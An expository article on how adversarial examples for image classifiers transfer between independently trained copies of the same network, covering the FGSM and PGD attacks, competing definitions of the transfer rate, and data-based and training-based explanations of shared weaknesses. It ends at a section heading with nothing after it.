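# Transfer of adversarial examples between independently trained copies of the same network

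## What is compared, and how transfer is counted

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a trained neural network misclassifies it. The alteration can be too small for a person to see. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) named these inputs and reported that an image altered to fool one network often fools another, even one trained on different images. Researchers call this transfer. It matters in practice because an attacker who cannot inspect a network can train a substitute, create adversarial examples for it, and try them on the original. Transfer is also evidence about where the weakness comes from. The clearest evidence comes from separately trained networks with the same design, because any failure to transfer must then be due to the training data or to chance differences between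 the training runs.

### Classifiers, seeds and copies

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, a list of $m$ pixel values) and returns one of $k$ labels. A neural network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. Its architecture is the number of layers, their widths and how they connect. Its weights are the adjustable numbers it uses to compute the scores. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that grows as the correct label's share of the total score shrinks.

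Training a network involves several random choices. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained twelve networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each with its own seed for the random number generator. The seed fixed the initial weights, the training examples used at each step, and the dropout masks, which switch off randomly chosen units during training. Networks that classify photographs are usually also trained with augmentation, which means random changes to the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used random crops and flips. Here, "seed" refers to all these random choices together, and a copy of a network is another network with the same architecture, trained independently.

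Studies differ in how much they vary between copies. The 102 classifiers in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) share one architecture and one training set and differ only in their initial weights. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, compared two copies of Inception v3, an image classifier, that differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training examples.

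A larger change is to train the two networks on disjoint subsets, meaning sets of examples from the same source with none in common. Such an experiment nearly always changes the seed as well, so its result combines the effects of both changes, and each network trains on fewer examples than it could have. Isolating the effect of the sample requires a second pair of networks trained on the same subset with different seeds.

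### Three attacks

In a transfer experiment, an adversarial example is made on one network, the source, and tested on another, the target. The attack is white-box with respect to the source, meaning that it uses the source's weights, but it uses no information from the target.

Szegedy and colleagues used a minimum-distortion attack. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes the network answer $l$:

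$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $\|r\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the last condition keeps every pixel within its legal range. Nobody can solve this exactly for deep networks in general, so they instead minimised $c|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,l)$ and searched over the weight $c$. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1, their networks with two hidden layers misclassified images after perturbations of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square).

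A minimum-distortion attack stops as soon as the source gives the wrong answer, so the example lies just past the source's decision boundary, the surface in input space where the predicted label changes. A copy whose boundary is slightly farther from the original image will still classify the example correctly, even if both networks are vulnerable in the direction of the perturbation. A low transfer rate from such an attack is therefore weak evidence that the two copies have different weaknesses.

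The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, fixes the size of the perturbation in advance:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

$J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct label and $\epsilon$ the perturbation budget. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows, for each pixel, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. FGSM moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The maximum norm, $\ell_\infty$, measures the perturbation by its largest change to any one pixel.

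One step of this kind can miss, because the gradient at $x$ may be a poor guide to the loss a full $\epsilon$ away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves the image back to the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves that set. Mądry and colleagues start each run from a random allowed point. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that starts from the unaltered image, called I-FGSM. Budgets depend on the data. Mądry and colleagues allowed 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale for MNIST and 8 out of 255 brightness levels for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Wang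 and colleagues allowed 16 out of 255 on larger photographs. Kurakin and colleagues found that the transfer rate between their two copies rose with the budget, so a rate is hard to interpret without its budget.

### The transfer rate

Let $F$ be the source, $G$ the target, and $x'$ the adversarial example that an attack on $F$ makes from $x$. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, defines the transfer rate as a conditional probability:

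$$T(F \to G) = \Pr\big[\,G(x') \neq y \;\big|\; F(x)=G(x)=y,\; F(x') \neq y\,\big]$$

The conditions to the right of the bar limit the count to images that both networks classify correctly when unaltered and on which the attack fools the source. The rate is the share of those images whose altered versions the target also misclassifies.

Suppose both networks classify the same 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly. The attack fools the source on 8,100 of these, and 4,050 of those 8,100 adversarial examples also fool the target. The transfer rate is then 50% of successful attacks, or 45% of the 9,000 eligible images. Other conventions also include the remaining 1,000 images. Suppose the target misclassifies 500 of them and classifies the other 500 correctly, with or without the attack.

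| Images in the denominator | Target errors counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks right at first, and the attack fools the source | 4,050 of 8,100 | 50% |
| Both networks right at first | 4,050 of 9,000 | 45% |
| Target right at first | 4,050 of 9,500 | 42.6% |
| All images, with only transferred errors counted | 4,050 of 10,000 | 40.5% |
| All images, with every target error counted | 4,550 of 10,000 | 45.5% |

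All five, or close variants of them, have been used in the literature. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) divides by the number of images that the target classified correctly before the attack. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of networks that do not share weaknesses, counts a transfer only when both networks are right on the clean image and wrong on the altered one, and divides by all images. Wang and colleagues count every error the target makes on any adversarial example, and rightly complain that the field has no standard criteria.

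*LOTOS* (2024), and later Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's thesis, argued for the conditional form because a joint probability depends on the accuracy of the two networks and the strength of the attack against the source, as well as on transfer. If the attack in the example above were weaker, fooling the source on only 4,500 images and the target on 2,250 of those, the conditional rate would stay at 50%, but the joint rate would drop from 40.5% to 22.5%.

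This is a good argument, but the conditional form does not entirely remove the attack's influence on the result. A weak attack succeeds mainly on images that are already near the boundary, and a copy may well misclassify those images too. The condition then selects images on which transfer is easier. The problem shrinks when the attack fools the source on nearly every image, as multi-step attacks on naturally trained networks (networks trained on unaltered examples) usually do.

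Kurakin and colleagues reported one experiment using both counts. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet photographs on one copy of Inception v3, with a maximum perturbation of 16 out of 255, and tested them on the other copy. The first count included only the images that the source copy classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The transfer rate was 56% for FGSM and 13% for a multi-step attack that pushes each image towards the label the network finds least likely. The second count included every error the target copy made on all 1,000 images, which lowered the FGSM rate to 52% and raised the multi-step rate to 32%.

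Much of the difference probably doesn't come from the attack, since an ordinary Inception v3 in the same paper misclassified about 22% of unaltered photographs. Even the 13% may slightly overstate transfer, because the first count required the source, but not the target, to classify the unaltered image correctly.

### Clean error, random noise and the white-box rate

Clean error is the share of unaltered images that a network gets wrong. Szegedy and colleagues fed adversarial examples generated for a network with two hidden layers to a heavily regularised linear classifier, which misclassified 21.1% of them. It also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images, so the attack did not increase its error. A second linear classifier, with lighter regularisation, misclassified 28.9% of the same adversarial examples but only 6.7% of the clean images, which shows real transfer. These pairs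 have different architectures, but the same comparison with clean error applies to copies.

The same explanation may apply to a result in the 2026 benchmark from Wang and colleagues. Three attacks of very different strength all produced error rates between 39.7% and 40.6% on a target that had been trained on adversarial examples made during the run (adversarial training). The error rate hardly changed with the attack, which suggests that the target already misclassified many of these images before they were perturbed. Its error rate on the unperturbed images would show whether it did.

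Random noise is the control, because any change to an image might cause some errors. An adversarial example is interesting only if it causes more errors than noise that is at least as large. Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to MNIST digits, compared with about 0.06 for their adversarial perturbations. Two networks with different hidden-layer widths made no errors on the noisy digits, but they misclassified 6.6% and 20.3% of each other's adversarial examples. Even the 6.6% error rate was therefore due to the direction of the perturbation rather than its size.

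The white-box rate is the success rate of an attack on the network whose weights it uses. Measured on the source, it shows whether the attack works at all. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM fooled the source, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of images, while FGSM fooled it on only 49.2%. On the target, VGG-16, FGSM had the higher rate, at 54.6% against 36.5% for I-FGSM. The target rates alone don't show that FGSM is the stronger attack, because the two attacks had such different success rates on the source.

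The white-box success rate on the target is the ceiling for the transfer rate. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the transfer success rate by the target's white-box success rate. A transfer rate of 30% remains 30% for a network that its own white-box attack defeats every time, but becomes 75% for a hardened network that resists the same attack on 60% of images. The ratio is undefined when the white-box rate is zero and unstable when it is close to zero.

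### Four questions under one name

The claim that adversarial examples "transfer between copies" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is often poor evidence for another.

White-box attacks on each copy can show whether every copy is vulnerable, without any transfer experiment. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. That result is compatible with no transfer, since the examples that fool one copy might fool none of the others.

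To test whether the copies are vulnerable on the same inputs, one compares which images an attack can make each network misclassify. The attack need not work in the same way on both networks. The test is informative only when attacks sometimes fail. If a white-box attack succeeds on 99% of images for each of two copies, the two sets of images must overlap on at least 98% of the test set, even if the copies' vulnerabilities are unrelated. Using a small perturbation budget or comparing the minimum distortion for each image avoids this problem.

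A perturbation transfers when it fools both networks, and the transfer rate counts this as a yes or no for each image. The angle between the perturbations that an attack computes on each network is a finer measure. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) started two networks from independent random weights and measured this angle after every training step. The perturbations began to align within the first few steps, before the accuracy of either network had started to improve. Copies can have partly aligned perturbations and still have a low transfer rate, for instance because the attack stopped at the decision boundary of the source network.

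Do both networks give the same wrong label? Same-label transfer is the strictest of the four, and it has its own counting problem. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial examples on a deep network and gave those that fooled it to a softmax classifier, a simple model with no hidden layers. The softmax classifier returned the deep network's wrong label in 54.6% of cases. Among the cases where both models erred, the agreement was 84.6%. The two figures fit together as a product:

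$$\Pr[\text{same wrong label}] = \Pr[\text{target errs}] \times \Pr[\text{same label} \mid \text{target errs}]$$

Dividing 54.6 by 84.6 shows that the softmax classifier erred on about 65% of the examples. With ten digits, a target that chose its wrong label at random would match the source's label about 11% of the time, so 84.6% is strong agreement. The 54.6% figure understates this agreement because examples that the target classifies correctly also lower it.

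Targeted attacks, which aim at a label chosen beforehand, test transfer more directly. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* measures targeted and untargeted transfer separately. *TRS* and Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny both define targeted transfer separately, requiring the target model to return the chosen label.

### Three views of the cause

On the data-distribution view, copies share weaknesses because they learn from the same kind of data, and any accurate classifier of such data would have them. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) proves a theorem to this effect under a particular model of how the data arise. On the learning view, copies share weaknesses because the architecture and training procedure lead every run to similar functions. On the single-model view, a weakness depends on the particular weights that one run reached, so a copy has mostly different weaknesses.

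The three views can each be partly right, and the published numbers are consistent with all of them. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) derives conditions on the data that guarantee transfer for simple classes of model, and also gives examples in which no transfer occurs. Published transfer rates between copies range from about 6%, for minimum-distortion examples between networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on disjoint halves of MNIST, to nearly 100%, for PGD examples between the wide, naturally trained CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues.

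## The view that the weakness comes from the data distribution

On this view, images contain faint patterns that predict the label and that a small change can reverse. A network trained for accuracy will use these patterns whatever its seed or training sample, because they improve its predictions. An attack that reverses a pattern for one copy therefore reverses it for the others. The earliest argument of this kind is about linear models.

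### The linear explanation

A linear classifier multiplies each of the $n$ input values by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses between two labels according to whether the sum exceeds a threshold. If $w$ is the list of weights and $\eta$ the perturbation, the new sum is

$$w^\top (x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

An attacker who may change each input value by at most $\epsilon$ gets the largest shift by moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The products $w_i\eta_i$ are then all positive, and

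$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

where $m$ is the average absolute weight. The $\ell_\infty$ size of the perturbation stays at $\epsilon$ however many pixels the image has, but the shift grows in proportion to $n$. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. Noise of the same size does much less. When each pixel moves up or down at random, the products mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is only $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$. For a 784-pixel MNIST image that is $28\epsilon m$, compared with $784\epsilon m$ for the aligned perturbation.

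The shift changes the label only if it exceeds the gap between the original sum and the threshold. This gap can also grow with $n$, since extra pixels can add evidence for the correct label. The derivation explains why aligned perturbations are much more effective than noise, but not how vulnerable a particular model is. On MNIST the gap was small. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that also outputs a probability, to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean digits and 99% of the digits altered by FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

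Transfer also requires separately trained models to end up with similar weights. Logistic regression has a convex loss, with no separate local minima, so the random choices in training have little effect on the final weights. The choice of sample also has little effect if the sample is large, because the training loss is an average over examples, and two large samples from the same source give nearly the same average and so nearly the same minimum. Goodfellow and colleagues give a shorter explanation, that the weights are similar because learning algorithms generalise. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions that learned similar weights from different subsets of the MNIST 3s and 7s.

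A perturbation can transfer even if the two models' weights don't match exactly. Suppose all weights have size $m$ and the two models agree on the sign at a fraction $p$ of the pixels. A perturbation made on the first model then shifts the second model's sum by $(2p-1)\epsilon m n$. With 80% agreement, this is 60% of the full shift. Even with 60% agreement, it is 20%, or about $157\epsilon m$ on MNIST, more than five times the effect of random noise.

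Extending this to deep networks is a hypothesis. Many units in modern networks are designed to behave almost linearly, because that makes them easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks therefore all resemble the linear classifier that the same training set would produce. This fits the strong agreement between their deep network and a softmax classifier, which gave the same wrong label on 84.6% of the examples that fooled both. They also tried a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. It gave the deep network's wrong label on 16.0% of the examples that fooled the deep network, and on 54.3% of those that fooled the RBF network as well.

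The RBF result fits the linear hypothesis but is hard to explain by the data alone, because the RBF network learned from the same digits. The near-linear response is a property of the network, and the data determine only its direction. The argument from convexity also fails for deep networks, which have many different sets of weights with similarly low loss. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that their hypothesis does not explain all the mistakes that different models share.

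### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, stated the data view without assuming that networks are nearly linear. Their definitions use two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled so that over the whole data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ it has mean zero and variance one. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if it correlates with the label:

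$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho$$

It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation that an attacker can choose for each input from the allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, with $\rho$ clearly above zero, but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. If the feature is a weighted sum of pixels, the attacker lowers the average in the second condition by exactly the linear shift $\epsilon m n$ divided by the sum's standard deviation.

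A small example shows why training for accuracy favours such features. Suppose an input has two independent measurements. The first is centred on $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 1. The second is centred on $+0.1$ or $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under the definitions, their usefulness is about 0.71 and 0.89, so the second predicts the label better. If an attacker can change each measurement by up to 0.2, the first figure drops to about 0.57 and the second to $-0.89$, so the first feature is robust and the second points to the wrong class.

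The most accurate classifier for this source adds the two measurements with weights in the ratio 1 to 40. An average member of the positive class scores $1 + 40 \times 0.1 = 5$, and the attacker can lower that to $-3.2$. Any run that learns this source well will arrive at roughly these weights, so every copy will be vulnerable to the same small change. Ilyas and colleagues proved a more general result for two Gaussian (bell-shaped) classes with the same pattern of variation. For a classifier that has learned the true distribution, the extra loss an attacker can cause depends only on the data's variances and the penalty on larger changes. For a fixed total variance, this extra loss is lowest when the data vary equally in every direction.

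### Training on adversarial images with the wrong labels

The definitions do not show that photographs contain useful, non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with an experiment in four steps.

1. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the ordinary training images.
2. For each training image they chose a target class $t$. In one version they drew $t$ at random. In the other, $t$ was always the class after the true one in a fixed order, so that on CIFAR-10 every dog was assigned the class "frog".
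3. They used PGD to alter each image slightly until the ResNet-50 classified it as $t$, and stored the altered image with the label $t$. The perturbations had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into nine classes of animal.
4. They trained a new network on the altered images alone, using ordinary training, and tested it on unaltered test images with the correct labels.

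To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. The new networks nevertheless learned to classify real photographs:

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Using the next class as the target makes the test stricter. With random targets, an image's visible content is unrelated to its label, but the perturbation might add a little visible content of the target class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a measurement by Gabriel Goh, who found that this leakage gives a small amount of accuracy. With the next class as the target, a network that learned from visible content would call dogs frogs on the test set and score below the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10. The 43.7% accuracy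 must therefore come from patterns in the perturbations that also occur in real images of the target class.

Two further checks support this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues scored the same network against shifted labels, so that "frog" counted as correct for a dog, its accuracy was only 16.2%. They also repeated the experiment with perturbations made on an adversarially trained network, which should contain few non-robust features. The new network's accuracy was then 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, because it had learned the visible content. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret. Of the 203 categories that make up the nine classes, 118 are dogs, so performance on dogs could account for much of the overall accuracy.

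The main result is strong evidence that the weakness comes from the data. The perturbations came from one network's weights, yet a second network that had never seen a correctly labelled image learned from them how to classify new photographs. If the perturbations had only exploited accidents of the first network's training, the second network would have learned nothing useful about real images.

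In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data but not the training procedure. For each training image, they took an unrelated image and altered it until an adversarially trained network represented the two in nearly the same way in its last hidden layer. They then gave the altered image the first image's label. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a CIFAR-10 network with 85.4% accuracy on clean images and about 48% under an attack with a budget of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images. When they used an ordinarily trained network to guide the alterations instead, accuracy under attack was below 1%. The robustness therefore came from the images, although an adversarially trained network still did much better under the same attack, at 82.5%.

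### From shared features to transfer

Ilyas and colleagues connected these features to transfer by training five architectures on the images altered to make one ResNet-50 predict the next class. They reasoned that an architecture that learns more from these images tends to pick up the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50, and so should be easier to fool with the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The architectures with higher test accuracy after training on the altered images did have higher transfer rates, meaning that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled normally trained networks of the same architecture. The same held for targeted attacks.

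Five architectures are a small sample, and their differences could affect both numbers for other reasons. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might learn more from ResNet-50's perturbations and share more of its weaknesses, whatever the data. The comparison also provides little direct evidence about copies, since they all share the same architecture. Under the data view, transfer between copies should be high throughout.

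Ilyas and colleagues did not claim that non-robust features explain every adversarial example, and they acknowledged that Preetum Nakkiran had made some that do not transfer and that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates two weaknesses: reliance on non-robust features, and sharpness in the loss, meaning that the loss changes abruptly after a small change. The paper measures an adversarial example's reliance on data features by how well the example transfers to copies with different initial weights. This is a reasonable measure if shared data cause the transfer, but it cannot test whether they do. A weakness that the architecture and training procedure create in every copy would also transfer, and the measure would count it as a feature of the data.

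A more direct objection is that the patterns may be useful only to networks trained in a particular way. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) took non-robust features obtained by attacking supervised networks, which learn from labelled examples, and tested them in self-supervised learning, which uses no labels. They became largely useless there, while robust features stayed as useful as natural ones. The paper concludes that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning. They can still be genuine regularities in the photographs, since the relabelling experiment shows that they help to classify new photographs. But if networks learn them only under one kind of training, then copies share them because of their common training as well as their common data. Most experiments on copies use the same kind of training throughout, so they can't separate the effects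 of data and training.

### When the data guarantee transfer, and when they don't

Tramèr and colleagues, besides measuring how many adversarial directions two networks share, asked what the data must be like for transfer to be certain. Their perturbation uses no network at all. With two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, let $\delta$ be half the difference between the average input of the positive class and that of the negative class, and let $\hat\delta$ be the same vector scaled to length one. The perturbation moves every input a distance $\epsilon$ towards the other class:

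$$r = -\epsilon\, y\, \hat\delta$$

The classifiers in the theorem have the form $f(x) = w^\top \phi(x) + b$, where $\phi$ is a fixed map from inputs to features. In a linear model $\phi(x)$ is $x$ itself, in a quadratic model it includes products of pairs of pixels, and in a neural network it is every layer except the last. Let $\delta_\phi$ be the same half-difference between the classes, measured on the features instead of the pixels. The effect of the perturbation on the features splits into a part along $\delta_\phi$ and a part at right angles to it:

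$$\phi(x+r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp}$$

The theorem has two conditions. The first is that the classifier's weights point broadly in the direction of $\delta_\phi$. Precisely, the cosine $\Delta$ of the angle between $w$ and $\delta_\phi$ must be much larger than the classifier's error rate. The second is

$$\mathbb{E}(-y\alpha) \ge 1 + \frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta}\,\mathbb{E}(|\beta|)$$

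If both conditions hold, the perturbed inputs fool the classifier with non-zero probability. The second condition requires that moving the pixels towards the other class also moves the features towards it, far enough to reach the boundary on average. If the features also move sideways by $\beta$, they must move further towards the other class, since in the worst case the sideways movement helps the classifier.

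For a linear model there is no sideways movement, and the second condition reduces to $\epsilon \ge \|\delta\|_2$, meaning that the perturbation has to cover half the distance between the two class averages. Accurate linear classifiers that meet the first condition are therefore all vulnerable to the same perturbation, whatever sample each one learned from. The perturbation is small when the class averages are close together, as they are in many image tasks.

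Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s with $\epsilon = 4$ in Euclidean length. They found that linear and quadratic models whose weights did not point towards $\delta_\phi$ at all had low accuracy, so accuracy and the first condition went together. The second condition held for every model except the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image.

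| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on shifted digits | Second condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | No |

One perturbation, computed from class averages alone, fooled models of four kinds, which is hard to explain without reference to the data. But the convolutional network, the closest of the four to modern image classifiers, was fooled least. The perturbation is also large. Tramèr and colleagues reported that the correct digit remained obvious, but Goodfellow found a 4 and a 9 in MNIST that are only 2.83 apart on the same measure. The theorem guarantees only a non-zero chance of fooling the classifier, and it depends on $\phi$, which in a neural network comes from training as well as from the data.

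Tramèr and colleagues also built a case in which transfer fails. They trained a linear and a quadratic model on ordinary images of 3s and 7s. Both exceeded 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of the adversarial examples made on one fooled the other. They then altered two pixels at the centre of every image, allowing negative values, so that the pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The product of the two pixels then identified the digit perfectly, but no weighted sum of them did, so only the quadratic model could use this artificial clue.

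Both new models remained vulnerable to small perturbations, but to different ones. The ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the two central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both models. The models were trained on the same images, and both were accurate and vulnerable, but this was not enough to produce transfer.

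This counterexample uses two different families of model, so it does not show that copies can fail to share weaknesses. It does show that the data view needs a further assumption about copies. If a dataset contains several patterns that predict the label, two models will share a weakness only if they rely on some of the same patterns. Copies are likely to do so because they have the same architecture, but the data do not guarantee it.

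### A bound for any two accurate classifiers

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* contains a theorem that drops every assumption about the model and makes a strong one about the data. It assumes that a smooth function $g$ generates every image $x = g(z)$ from a list $z$ of $d$ independent random numbers, each with a standard normal distribution. Smooth means that a small change in $z$ makes only a small change in the image:

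$$\|g(z) - g(z')\| \le \omega(\|z - z'\|_2)$$

for some increasing function $\omega$ that is small when the change in $z$ is small. Let $f$ and $h$ be any two classifiers that disagree on at most a fraction $\delta$ of the images, which is true if each one misclassifies at most $\delta/2$ of them. If no class is too common (its probability plus $\delta$ must not exceed one half), the probability that a single perturbation $v$ of size at most $\eta$ changes the answers of both classifiers is at least

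$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2} - 2\delta$$

In the simplest case, $g$ stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, so $\omega^{-1}(\eta) = \eta/L$. Setting $\eta = 2L$ gives a probability of at least $0.83 - 2\delta$. Two classifiers that are each wrong on at most 2.5% of images therefore share a perturbation of this size on at least 73% of images. Whether $2L$ is small depends on $d$. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as $z$, a typical image has length about $\sqrt{d}$. With $L = 1$, the shared perturbation is about 20% of the image's length when $d$ is 100, and 2% when $d$ is 10,000.

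The proof uses the fact that, in a normal distribution of any dimension, nearly every point lies within a short distance of any set that contains at least half the probability. For each class, the images that neither classifier puts in that class form such a set. So most images that both classifiers put in the class are close to an image that neither puts there, and the difference between the two images is a perturbation that fools both classifiers.

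Because both classifiers are accurate, that neighbour will usually be a real image of another class. The perturbation might turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and both classifiers would then be right to change their answers. The theorem describes a shared weakness only when the perturbation is too small to change what a person sees. The paper notes that its bounds concern the size of a perturbation, not whether people can perceive it.

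The paper found a large gap between the theory and real networks. For a single classifier, the same reasoning gives a bound without the $2\delta$ term. On CIFAR-10, with a trained image generator standing in for $g$, this bound implied that perturbations of a tenth of the image's length would fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. Perturbations of about 0.0002 of the image's length, more than 400 times smaller, were enough to fool two naturally trained networks. An adversarially trained network required perturbations ten times as large as those, still about 50 times smaller than the bound. Ilyas and colleagues similarly object that explanations of this type cannot fully account for what happens in practice, because training can produce reasonably robust classifiers on the same datasets.

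The theorem also does not show that an attack would find the shared perturbation, which might be one of thousands of small perturbations that fool the source copy. Two accurate copies could therefore satisfy the bound on most images and still have a transfer rate close to zero.

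## The view that the weakness comes from how networks learn

On the learning view, the data can't be the whole explanation, because training often produces a fragile classifier even when the same data allow a robust one. Many different sets of weights fit the same training examples, and gradient descent tends to reach a particular kind of solution even though the loss doesn't require it. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. If every training run has the same bias, copies will end up with similar weaknesses even if their random seeds differ.

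### A robust network exists, but training does not find it

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a result of this kind for data that form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. Each cluster has a label, $+1$ or $-1$, and a centre $\mu^{(j)}$ of length $\sqrt d$. The centres are nearly at right angles to one another, so clusters with different labels are far apart. The network has one hidden layer and a single output, whose sign is the predicted label:

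$$N(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\phi(w_j^\top x + b_j), \qquad \phi(a)=\max(0,a)$$

The function $\phi$ is called a ReLU, and a hidden unit is active when its input is positive.

A robust network for these data is easy to construct with one hidden unit per cluster, setting $w_j = 4\mu^{(j)}/d$, $b_j=-2$ and $v_j$ to the cluster's label. Each unit outputs $4-2=2$ at its own cluster's centre and is off at the other centres, where its input is about $-2$. Only one unit affects the output near a typical point, and Frei and colleagues proved that changing the predicted label takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$, a fixed fraction of the length of a cluster centre.

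Training leads elsewhere. Frei and colleagues studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems had shown that once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow moves the weights $\theta$ towards the direction of a solution to

$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N(x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every training example}$$

The limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be the minimum itself. Either way, training favours solutions that classify every example by a fixed margin using small weights.

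An example with $d = 10{,}000$ suggests why small weights lead to fragility. It has 24 clusters, half with each label, whose centres have length 100 and are exactly at right angles to each other. With a separate unit for each cluster and no offsets $b_j$, the squared weights must add up to at least 0.48 to give every centre an output of $+1$ or $-1$. Two units can produce the same outputs with a total of 0.14, if one points along the sum of all the positive centres and the other along the sum of all the negative ones. Because the two-unit network uses each unit for many clusters, a small movement towards every opposing centre at once, and away from every centre with the input's own label, adds up to a large change in the output. A perturbation of length 20 brings its output to zero, compared with 50 for the robust network.

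Frei and colleagues proved that every network gradient flow can reach has this weakness, up to constants. The perturbation is

$$z = \eta \sum_{j} y^{(j)}\mu^{(j)}, \qquad \|z\| \le C\sqrt{\frac{d}{c^2 k}}$$

where $\eta$ is a positive scale, $C$ a constant and $c$ a lower bound on the share of clusters with each label. Subtracting $yz$ from an input with label $y$ changes the predicted label on nearly all new inputs. The robust network resists perturbations proportional to $\sqrt d$, so the gap between the two networks grows with the number of clusters.

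The direction of $z$ depends only on the cluster centres, not on the network's seed or width. The training sample only has to include every cluster, which about $k\ln^2 d$ examples will do with high probability. Two copies trained on disjoint subsets would therefore very probably share the weakness. The data don't make the weakness inevitable, though, because the robust network fits the same data. Frei and colleagues make a similar comparison with a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example. When the clusters are tight, this classifier is as accurate as the trained network and much harder to fool.

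In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, the sum of the centres defines a useful, non-robust feature. In both views the feature is in the data, but here the trained network relies on it even though it could be just as accurate without it.

The theorem covers only two-layer networks trained on linearly separable data, indefinitely and in infinitely small steps. Like the bound for any two accurate classifiers, it shows only that a shared perturbation exists. Photographs may also be too complex for a robust solution to be so easy to write down. The theorem is still the clearest proof that training can reliably produce the same weakness even when the data allow a robust solution.

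### Adversarial examples computed before training

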